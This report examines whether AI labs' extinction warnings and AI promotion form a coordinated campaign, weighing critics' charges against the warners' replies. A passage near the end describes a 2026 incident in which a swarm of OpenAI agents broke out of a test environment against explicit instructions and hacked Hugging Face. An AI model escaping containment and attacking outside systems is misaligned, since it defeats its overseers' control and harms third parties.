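# Are AI doom warnings and AI hype one coordinated campaign?

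## The claim, its versions and the people it concerns

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also warn that it could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) recounted. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. About three weeks after Anthropic's warning to shareholders, investors bought $81 billion of its shares, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. It was the largest initial public offering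 (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*.

Anthropic's founders told shareholders in a letter that the company was founded largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and the company presented its share sale as a step toward reducing the risks, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Many people do not believe this explanation. When a company warns of catastrophe and spends hundreds of billions of dollars to go faster, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", according to a September 2026 Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*. Some of them conclude that the warnings and the hype are parts of one campaign. Others think that different people, with different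 beliefs and interests, are behind each. A third group agrees that there is a campaign but blames AI safety advocates and their donors.

### Terms

A *doom warning* here means a public statement that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Philosophers use "existential risk" slightly more broadly, to include a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people arguing about AI mostly mean extinction. Warnings about lost jobs or cyberattacks are not doom warnings. Critics often treat them as the same, which is unhelpful because outsiders can check within months whether a model helps hackers, but can't check a claim about extinction that way.

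*Hype* is promotion that claims more for a technology than the evidence supports. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a similar definition from the scholar Placani: "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". By either definition, even heavy advertising is not hype if it is accurate, and a boast can stop being hype once the technology improves enough to match it. A doom warning can also be hype if the speaker exaggerates what AI can do.

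*The alternation* is the switching between alarm and promotion. A single speaker may do both, either at different times or at once. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June 2026, within a fortnight, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown in AI development, released new flagship models and filed to go public. The alarm and the promotion may also come from different speakers, as when an investor promises utopia on Monday and a computer scientist predicts extinction on Tuesday. A company that does both has something to explain, but the investor and the scientist may simply disagree.

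### Motive and truth

Whether the warnings are true is a separate question from why people make them. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point: "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." The two researchers want work on superhuman AI stopped, so they have an obvious stake in saying so, but the logic seems right. Likewise, a sincere person can be wrong about extinction.

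Anyone who takes Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% on trust needs to know whether he has reason to inflate it, while someone who works through the technical arguments can ignore him. This report examines the motive and organisation behind the warnings, not the chance of extinction.

### The people

*Frontier labs* are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have warned of AI doom while running these companies. Leaders of the large technology companies have mostly played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, for example, sell AI without warning customers that it might cause human extinction. The two groups overlap. Google owns DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who has warned of extinction for more than a decade, runs his own AI company.

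Investors fund the labs and want a return. Lab employees also have a financial interest, because the labs pay them. They have less say over strategy than the labs' leaders but more contact with the technology. They work with models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios points out, so some of their fear concerns things outsiders cannot yet inspect.

Safety nonprofits campaign to limit or halt advanced AI. One, the British group ControlAI, pays popular video makers to carry its message. Researchers of AI's present harms study bias, surveillance, labour conditions and environmental damage, and many of them regard doom warnings as a diversion. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the companies are in effect saying "look over here" while the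 damage goes on. Writers often label the nonprofits "AI safety" and the researchers "AI ethics".

Advocates of faster development think both groups exaggerate. One of them, Marc Andreessen, promotes "effective accelerationism", the view that society should build AI as fast as it can. He also invests in technology, so he belongs to two groups, which is common in this dispute.

*Effective altruism* connects several of these groups, and critics on the left and right both bring it up. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Some members came to hold that preventing catastrophes such as pandemics, nuclear war or rogue AI should take priority over nearer causes, a view called longtermism. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the movement's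 largest funder of AI work, Open Philanthropy, has paid for AI safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. So the same donors have supported people who warn about the labs and people who work inside them. That could look like a coordinated network, or like the result of a few rich people caring about a subject that hardly anyone else was funding.

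### Four versions of the charge

The *coordination version* holds that people agreed to use alarm and promotion together as a strategy. The commentator Jim Stewartson comes close to it in *Chatbot Doomerism*, a post on the blog Mind War. He cites reports that Microsoft and Google pay influencers $400,000 to $600,000 to tell audiences how amazing AI will be, or how scary, "depending on the marketing campaign". Paying for praise is ordinary advertising, so supporting this version would require evidence that the same companies also commissioned the scary messages.

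Such an agreement has a precedent. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, describes that meeting and wonders whether AI executives held a secret one of their own in the spring of 2023. He thinks it "more likely" that they saw how powerful the existential-risk story was "and pushed ahead".

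He settles on the *shared-incentive version*, in which companies sound the alarm because it benefits them, without any agreement among them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists supposed benefits including publicity for a product that sounds powerful, influence over regulators, and relief from awkward questions about copyright, privacy and pay. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors.

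The *side-effect version* is the more modest claim that sincere warnings also work as advertising, whatever the speaker intends. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that it is part of the sale "intentional or not". Richard Seymour makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), though he does not doubt the good faith of the Anthropic researchers he criticises.

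These last two versions differ on whether the speaker would keep warning if it stopped being profitable. If not, the incentive explains the warning; otherwise, the publicity is only a side benefit for the company.

In the *safety-campaign version*, safety advocates and their funders organise the alarm to win regulation or power, and the companies may be among the victims. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires had funded with $1 billion. He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister".

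### One piece of evidence, several charges

These versions are easy to tell apart on paper, yet people regularly offer evidence for one of them as proof of another.

Timing is the weakest evidence for a coordinated campaign. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a burst of doom warnings. An Issues & Insights editorial, excerpted in Welborn's *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (2026), argued that "there are no accidents" in public relations, so somebody must have arranged the panic. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, linked the warnings to a push for new regulation, while Marx linked them to the search for investors. The timing alone cannot support both explanations. The warnings could also have spread without an organiser, because by 2026 there was already a public backlash against AI for them to join. Fortune (2026) noted that there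 was no such backlash when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a similar warning in May 2023. David Strom, who thinks someone planned the panic in advance, conceded in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026) that "there is no direct proof".

A subtler confusion is to treat a benefit as proof of a motive. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how OpenAI told a frightening story about its GPT-4 model in a public safety document and left out the human prompts and interventions behind it. The writer suggests that the motive was perhaps commercial, calling such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". They are right to criticize the omission, which made the model look more capable than it was. But the motive is conjecture, and carelessness or a wish to keep the story short would have led to the same omission.

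The financial benefit of extinction warnings is also less certain than critics assume. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in AI investment and found none. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry came afterwards. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the paper predates the share sales of 2026. Even so, anyone who argues that fear raised the money needs to address the ChatGPT explanation.

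Another argument for coordination is that the warnings and the hype share language. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats salvation and apocalypse as a "dual narrative" that makes human-level AI seem urgent and unavoidable. That may well describe the effect on readers, but the paper's examples of hope and fear come largely from different people, and Yudkowsky, who is among the fearful, wants work on human-level AI stopped. Sacks made a similar leap when he attributed a gap in a poll to "propaganda money". In that poll, 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% of Americans. Adelstein replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and that the donors Sacks blamed don't pay anyone to warn about those.

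### What each version predicts

A fairer test is to work out beforehand what should be true if each version is right. The table does this for six questions, and the following sections check the answers.

| | Coordination | Shared-incentive | Side-effect | Safety-campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who warns** | Parties to the agreement, in matching language | Firms that gain from alarm; firms that would lose by it stay quiet | People with and without a stake, including the labs' opponents | Safety nonprofits and people with ties to their donors |
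| **When they warn** | On a plan, with alarm and promotion taking turns | When money or favourable rules are in reach; less once alarm becomes costly | When research or incidents worry them, whatever the business calendar | Around bills, elections and funded publicity drives |
| **What they say in private** | Plans, scripts, assigned roles | Little fear, or talk of how the warning will sell | The same fears as in public | Talk of messaging and political goals, perhaps with real fear |
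| **What they give up** | Nothing the plan does not repay | Less than the warning earns them | Sometimes pay, shares, sales or a career | Perhaps a job, with a funded post to go to |
| **Who pays them** | A common source behind both alarm and promotion | Each firm's own investors and customers | No single pattern; some have no paymaster in the field | A small circle of donors |
| **Which laws they seek** | Rules the firms drafted jointly to suit themselves | Rules that weigh more on rivals, or none that bind | Rules that would restrain their own employer, or no laws at all | Strict limits, pauses or bans, over the labs' objections |

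The timing row does little to distinguish the versions, because the labs release models and raise money so often that a warning on almost any date would fall close to some commercial event. Private statements would distinguish them much better, but they seldom become public. A secret agreement would leave few traces, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence against the coordination version.

Sacrifice is probably the best of the public tests. Economists call an act a *costly signal* when someone who does not believe the message would lose more by it than someone who does. Someone who wanted to make money and privately thought the danger imaginary would have little reason to give up a fortune over it. The row on laws also matters because, if either company-centred version were true, we would expect *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain.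 A firm that lobbies for a law against its own interest does not fit that pattern.

More than one column can also be right, about different people. A chief executive may sincerely believe a warning that also helps the company's sales, and a nonprofit may run a paid campaign about a danger its staff really fear. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, by Weiss-Blatt, makes two of the charges: that alarm about AI supports OpenAI's sales pitch, and that some safety advocates sell panic for a living. Both can be true, but they need separate evidence because one is about a company's sales and the other is about a campaigner's livelihood.

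## How critics explain alarm and promotion together

Most critics of the warnings agree that talk of extinction helps the AI business. They disagree about whether anyone intends that effect, and some of the most quoted critics think intent hardly matters.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in a February 2021 essay, almost two years before ChatGPT, and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining largely about other critics. Companies had promised that self-driving cars, genetic engineering or cryptocurrency would transform society, and many critics accepted those forecasts without checking whether they were likely, and turned them into threats. Vinsel says, in a passage Belshaw quotes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, that it is as if they take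 start-ups' press releases and "cover them with hellscapes". He also criticized university researchers, who had won large grants to study the risks of successive "emerging" technologies and had often repeated the promoters' boldest claims.

Alarm can help a company's marketing without anyone planning it, as happened with Facebook. After 2016, many people believed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to swing the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out, as Weiss-Blatt recalls in Techdirt, that this kind of alarm supported Facebook's own sales pitch, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Facebook did not want the scandal. Criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense requires no intent to sell and often comes entirely from people outside the company.

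Later users of the term "criti-hype" added to its meaning. LeCun (2023), then the chief AI scientist at Meta, praised the essay and described criti-hype as work that magnifies "the imagined dangers of a new technology". By calling the dangers "imagined", he assumed they were not real. Vice introduced a podcast on the subject by saying that stories of ruinous technology are "what people tell you when they're selling something", which shifts the suspicion from critics to sellers.

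In a September 2026 essay in Jacobin, Richard Seymour applies the word to people inside the labs. His examples are Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic started that month's burst of warnings, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance of AI-driven extinction within a decade above 10%. An insider who exaggerates a company's power gives it free advertising, as an outsider would, but may also own part of the company. Seymour still grants that both men believe what they say.

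Seymour thinks the researchers are confused. In his account, a language model is a fixed mathematical function and doesn't have goals any more than a thermostat does. Researchers describe it as if it had goals because the description often predicts its behaviour. Philosophers call this taking the "intentional stance". Seymour thinks researchers go wrong when they treat the goal as a real cause inside the machine, one that can produce further goals such as staying switched on or gathering resources. The distinction is fair, but it may not make the machines any safer, since a chess program can win without wanting to in any sense Seymour would accept.

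Seymour's account of the alternation between alarm and promotion is more persuasive. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe may conclude that careful developers must build it before careless ones do, and their fear then becomes a reason to raise money and go faster. Seymour notes that such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. If he is right, the same belief leads people both to warn about AI and to launch AI products, without anyone having to lie.

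In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer Cal Newport mocks this reasoning by imagining Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The labs' excuse may be self-serving, but it is coherent. Ford could keep its customers safe by no longer selling the truck, but if one lab stopped, its rivals' AI would still threaten everyone, at least if the lab is right about the danger.

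In a harsher post on X shortly before his essay came out, Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" that "techbros" had been pushing for more than a decade "as a PR game" (Phillips, 2026, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). This is a charge of intent, because people who play a PR game know they are playing it. The essay's version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone intended.

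### One worldview with two endings

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna deny that AI optimists and pessimists are really opponents. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* has a chapter on "doomers", who expect AI to kill us, and "boosters", who expect it to solve our problems. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says both camps believe that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, which makes theirs "the same position with just a different twist at the end". Hanna adds that they are often the same people, or move in the same circles.

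The critics are partly right. Both camps expect enormously powerful machines, and anyone who thinks chatbots are a parlour trick will see little difference between them. But some of the best-known doomers don't think the technology is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book to persuade governments to stop it, so they presumably think it can be stopped. The camps also want different laws. Many doomers ask for regulation, which boosters "rail against" according to the summary in *The AI Con* (2025), net.wars' review of the book.

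Hanna's example doesn't support her argument much either. She cites *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which everyone dies in one of the two endings, and says its lead author works at OpenAI. But the author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company the year before.

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a historical version of the argument. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are futurist movements whose followers hope to improve the human body with technology, live much longer, create superhuman machines or spread through space. "Rationalist" refers to the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong. Effective altruism and longtermism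 supplied money and moral arguments.

In the paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. They trace the values behind that goal to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that AGI's builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Torres (2023) says in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* that AI boosters and doomers have "common origins" in the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies.

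There is fairly good biographical evidence that AI alarm and AI promotion have common origins. Yudkowsky began by wanting to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and he still thinks humanity will need it to settle other solar systems. Marc Andreessen, who attacks the doomers, described himself on Twitter for a while as a "TESCREAList". New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* finds the same overlap in Elon Musk and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who both promoted technology with extravagant claims, warned of an AI apocalypse and had links to effective altruism. The article adds that a cynic would say the alarm kept them in the news, "but they might actually believe it, too."

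A shared ideology explains the alternation between alarm and promotion without any deceit. People who believe that AI will decide humanity's fate will be both excited and frightened by it. Ethan Zuckerman, who uses the TESCREAL label critically in Prospect, describes both the doomers and the accelerationists as sincere. Gebru and Torres make the harsher charge that talk of safety shields companies from scrutiny, though it could do so even if everyone who talks this way is sincere.

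Common origins don't show that the groups cooperate now. Protestants and Catholics also have common origins, but they have often been opponents. Schneier on Security (2023) takes almost the opposite approach and sorts the AI camps by vocabulary, arguing that people who speak of safety, ethics, security or economics tend to want different things. The link to eugenics also doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but researchers still use the correlation coefficient.

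### Distraction from present harms

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna begin the first chapter of *The AI Con* with this scene because they think he asked the wrong question. They call p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" while companies profit from other people's work and data.

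Bender and Hanna's own examples of doom are people whom automated systems have already harmed. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because face-recognition software had matched his driving-licence photo to a thief on a surveillance video. In 2023 the police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours on similar evidence, although she was eight months pregnant and the car thief in the footage visibly wasn't. Bender and Hanna also describe apps that teenagers use to make fake pornography of their classmates, and an Israeli system, the Gospel, that greatly increased the number of bombing targets in Gaza.

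"Ruse" and "con" mean deliberate deception. Yet in the same chapter Bender and Hanna allow that sellers sometimes "seem to believe their own marketing", and add that what matters is that they can sell it that way. This is a bit slippery, because someone who believes the story isn't running a con. Readers could easily conclude that the book has caught executives lying, when it has mainly described who benefits.

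Bender and Hanna also use the doomers' priorities as evidence against them. In a passage quoted in Walters (2025), *The ouroboros of hype*, they write that anyone who cared about humanity's future would be working to cut carbon emissions, but the industry instead builds ever larger models that use more energy. *Beyond the Hype*, their own summary, contrasts AI, which they say won't kill us all, with climate change, which might. This is a fair complaint against companies that claim to be saving the planet, but it is less convincing as a test of sincerity, since many doomers rank the risks differently. Seymour recalls in Jacobin that early investors in OpenAI such as Musk warned that climate change was bad but wouldn't kill everyone, while AI could.

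Other critics point to different present harms. Marx thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Branko Marcetic's Jacobin essay *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that if people overstate what AI can do, armies and hospitals will use it before it is ready, and staff who don't know its weaknesses will trust its mistakes. So exaggerated warnings could do damage even if they didn't distract from other problems.

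The science writer Philip Ball is more interested in who sets the terms of the argument. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build things no one else can understand. When such men say their creation may kill us, he argues, journalists react with alarm instead of asking how they know. He complains that the coverage of Coxon and Hubinger assumed that people who make the technology must know best. His criticism of the coverage seems right, because training a language model doesn't make someone an authority on how governments, armies and markets would react to a dangerous one.

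Ball thinks the tech giants exploited the myth "ruthlessly", and so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". But he also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man ran an AI company. The industry may benefit greatly from the story without having invented it.

All of these writers claim that doom warnings take attention from other harms. Surveys and experiments can test that claim. Some of the writers also claim that somebody wants this to happen, which is much harder to test.

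### The tobacco strategy in reverse

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, of the German research group AlgorithmWatch, comes closest to describing a plan. The cigarette companies that met in 1953 called for more research to play down a harm that was already killing people. Kayser-Bril says AI executives instead talk up a harm that hasn't happened so that politicians will worry less about those that have. He finds this very unusual, and says even the nuclear industry, which really could cause a catastrophe, never tried it.

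He supports the comparison with a sequence of events. US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing new language models, but none of the executives who signed it paused development. Europe was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warnings of extinction, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

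Kayser-Bril thinks Musk had done something similar before. In 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules in tubes, and Kayser-Bril says he did it to stop California's high-speed railway.

The sequence is suggestive, but it has some gaps. Nonprofits organised both famous letters of 2023, and neither Altman nor Amodei signed the one that asked for a pause. Von der Leyen may have borrowed the language of extinction because hundreds of scientists had just used it. If distraction was the aim, warning of extinction was also a risky way to achieve it. A tobacco company that asked for more research could expect politicians to wait, but a company that tells them its product might kill everyone may get a ban. Phillips reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently.

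The evidence of intent is also much stronger in the tobacco case. Lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal pages, including a 1969 memo in which an executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Kayser-Bril cites nothing like that from an AI company. He favors the explanation that executives saw that the story worked over the idea that they met in secret. That still accuses them of acting with intent, but it doesn't require any agreement between them.

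### Advertising, whatever the speaker intends

Michael Serazio, the professor of communication, explains the combination of alarm and promotion by the cost of AI, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have a motive. The companies have raised vast sums for a technology whose business model is still speculative, and the investment pays off only if people use AI for nearly everything. To justify their valuations, he argues, the companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end history sounds more powerful than any other. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf."

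Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be true, heartfelt and good for business at once. He notes that the March 2023 letter also described an out-of-control race and a danger to humanity, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. A New Republic column, *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), makes a similar point about Anthropic, which warns and then raises tens of billions. The order of events doesn't show that the warning brought in the money in either case, because the companies' products were also improving fast.

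Serazio's own research complicates his thesis a little. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies have advertised AI as a helper for book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If fear sold chatbots to the public, one might expect some of these adverts to use it. Perhaps calling its product dangerous helps a company with investors, while a cosy message works better on customers.

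### Critics who blame the warners

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, thinks AI is far safer than doomers believe. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, he asks why well-informed people would say otherwise. He suggests that some companies want rules that burden their competitors, especially those that give their models away, and that some entrepreneurs use the danger to excite investors. Fear is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company present its own product as the safe one or a legislator pose as a saviour. People who sell help with complying with safety laws benefit when there are more such laws.

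Ng also describes how a person could become an alarmist without deciding to. Someone gets praise for a mild remark about danger, so they make a stronger one. After a while they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. This is plausible, though it applies just as well to people who win an audience by mocking doomers. Unlike many of his allies, Ng cautions that the motives behind any particular person's actions "are hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about policies. He also declares an interest, as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

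In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen divides people who warn about AI into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", a comparison borrowed from the economics of regulation. During Prohibition, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are executives who hope regulation will protect them from smaller rivals. He suspects some of the Baptists are really bootleggers, since universities and campaign groups pay them to criticise AI. By that standard he is also an interested party, because his venture capital firm invests in start-ups that new rules might burden.

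Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticizes both OpenAI and the campaigners, but she is kinder to the company. Altman "is at least using apocalyptic AI marketing for actual OpenAI products", she writes in Techdirt, whereas for people such as Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, the panic itself is the product. Her evidence about Altman is a collection of his frightening remarks going back to 2016, when he told a journalist he had stored guns, gold and gas masks. But OpenAI was then a new nonprofit with nothing to sell, so the early remarks fit sincere fear or a taste for drama better than marketing.

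Another problem is that her definition of a doomer assumes bad faith. Its criteria include inventing scenarios, not bothering with evidence and wanting financial support from frightened people. The definition doesn't account for someone who has evidence, draws a frightening conclusion from it and also needs a salary.

Weiss-Blatt also quotes Yann LeCun, who called AI doomism nearly "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion". The comparison is harsh but doesn't allege fraud, since people who believe in an apocalypse are usually sincere. David Sacks does allege organisation, as his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" suggests. A month before he used it, he had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. He therefore blames both a company and the nonprofits that criticise it, and treats them as on the same side.

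Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who himself wants stronger AI safety rules, thinks the warners unintentionally helped the companies they meant to slow down. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that by announcing AGI was close, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity", which was more credible because it came from people nominally independent of the industry. The White House came to see language models as vital to the nation. When Amodei refused to let the US military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human control, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned to OpenAI. Marcus thinks the exaggeration helped make Hegseth so aggressive.

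Marcus presents this last step as a guess ("perhaps in part"), and it probably can't be more than that, since officials had plenty of other reasons to want AI, including what they could see it do. He also assumes that the doomers had wildly overrated the technology, but the failures he listed in 2025, such as an inability to act without human help in almost any domain, now look dated. If the forecasts were sound, the publicity could still have helped the companies, but the doomers would not have been overselling the technology.

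Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* presents a milder form of his view, that the doomers reach their conclusions in good faith and people with other intentions exploit them. This would explain why sincere warnings so often benefit the companies.

### Worldviews and arguments

Sigal Samuel, who trained in philosophy, tried to judge the dispute on its merits and couldn't. Her 2025 Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, compares the dispute to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. She found Yudkowsky and Soares alarmingly persuasive while she was reading them, then found people who regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, persuasive too. She concluded that each side has a worldview made of assumptions, values and rules about what counts as evidence, and that these parts support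 one another so well that a faulty one is hard to spot.

Samuel accuses neither side of insincerity, although "selling" in the headline suggests marketing. Her account helps explain why the two sides keep questioning each other's motives. When the other side's argument seems to have no force at all, people are tempted to think that nobody could really believe it and that its supporters must be making it for money.

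In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint, but only about the doomers. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and say they would like to answer the people who accuse them of destroying the world but can find "no standard argument to respond to". But a coordinated campaign would presumably have written an agreed text, so a movement without one is poor evidence of coordination.

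### The warners' reply

People who take the danger seriously mostly reply to these critics, as Yudkowsky and Soares's website does, that the motive behind a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. Leigh Phillips made the same point to fellow socialists in Jacobin, which also published Seymour. Phillips points out that "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" doesn't teach that there are no wolves. False alarms are dangerous because they make people ignore the real one, so the sensible response to suspected criti-hype is to look at the evidence again.

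Phillips cites as evidence a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, against explicit instructions, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He also lists people and institutions that worry about AI without selling it, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the British government's AI Security Institute. This evidence weakens the claim that alarm about AI is merely industry self-interest. But Bailey was warning about a threat to banks, not to humanity's existence, so a sceptic could accept everything he says and still think Hubinger's 10% is far too high.

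In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) likewise tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. People who agree with him see the search for motives as a distraction. That is a fair objection when the question is how dangerous AI is, but a weaker one when someone asks a government for a law they would benefit from.

The table lists what each critic alleges. Several use the language of deception but, read closely, don't claim that the speakers are lying.

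| Critic | Explanation | Intent alleged | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Vinsel | Critics repeat promoters' claims and turn them into threats | No plan to help the companies | Promoters, and researchers who win grants |
| Richard Seymour in Jacobin | Insiders mistake a useful description of AI for a real mind with goals | None in his essay; a "PR game" in his post on X | AI companies seeking investment |
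| Bender and Hanna | Doomers and boosters share one view, which hides present harms | A "con", though some sellers may believe it | A few large companies and their owners |
| Timnit Gebru and Torres | Both camps grew out of the same futurist ideologies | Use of "safety" to evade accountability | Companies building AGI |
| Marx | Frightening stories win press coverage and impress investors | Yes, to make money | AI companies |
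| Ball | The industry sets the terms of debate with a myth of genius | Yes at first; now it seems to believe the myth | Silicon Valley's largest companies |
| Kayser-Bril | Talk of future risk draws politicians away from present harm | Yes, but probably no secret agreement | AI companies facing regulation |
| Serazio | Warnings make the product sound powerful | Not needed | AI companies and their investors |
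| Andrew Ng in The Batch | Money, attention and habit reward alarm | Sometimes; hard to know for any one person | Large AI developers, some entrepreneurs and politicians |
| Marc Andreessen | Sincere believers give cover to people who profit from rules | Mixed | Large companies that want protection from rivals |
| Nirit Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt | Panic sells products and supports careers | Yes | OpenAI, and campaigners who live by the panic |
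| LeCun | Doomism resembles an apocalyptic religion | None | Nobody named |
| David Sacks | Rich donors fund a network of alarmists | Yes, an organised campaign | Effective altruist donors, and Anthropic |
| Marcus | Warners exaggerated AI's power and so advertised it | None; mostly good intentions | AI companies, against the warners' wishes |
| Sigal Samuel in Vox | Each side takes its worldview for an argument | None | Nobody named |

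## When a company gains by calling its own product dangerous

Most of these critics assume that a company can make money by warning people about its own product. In most industries that would be a strange plan. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, wonders whether any company would really choose a marketing strategy "based on how damaging its product can be". But such warnings could still make a company money in several ways, some more convincing than others.

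### How a warning could pay

Investors pay for the profits they expect a company to make. Serazio argues that a warning makes an AI sound powerful. If so, an investor who believes the warning will expect the company to earn a great deal. A warning may also be more convincing than a boast, because people expect companies to boast.

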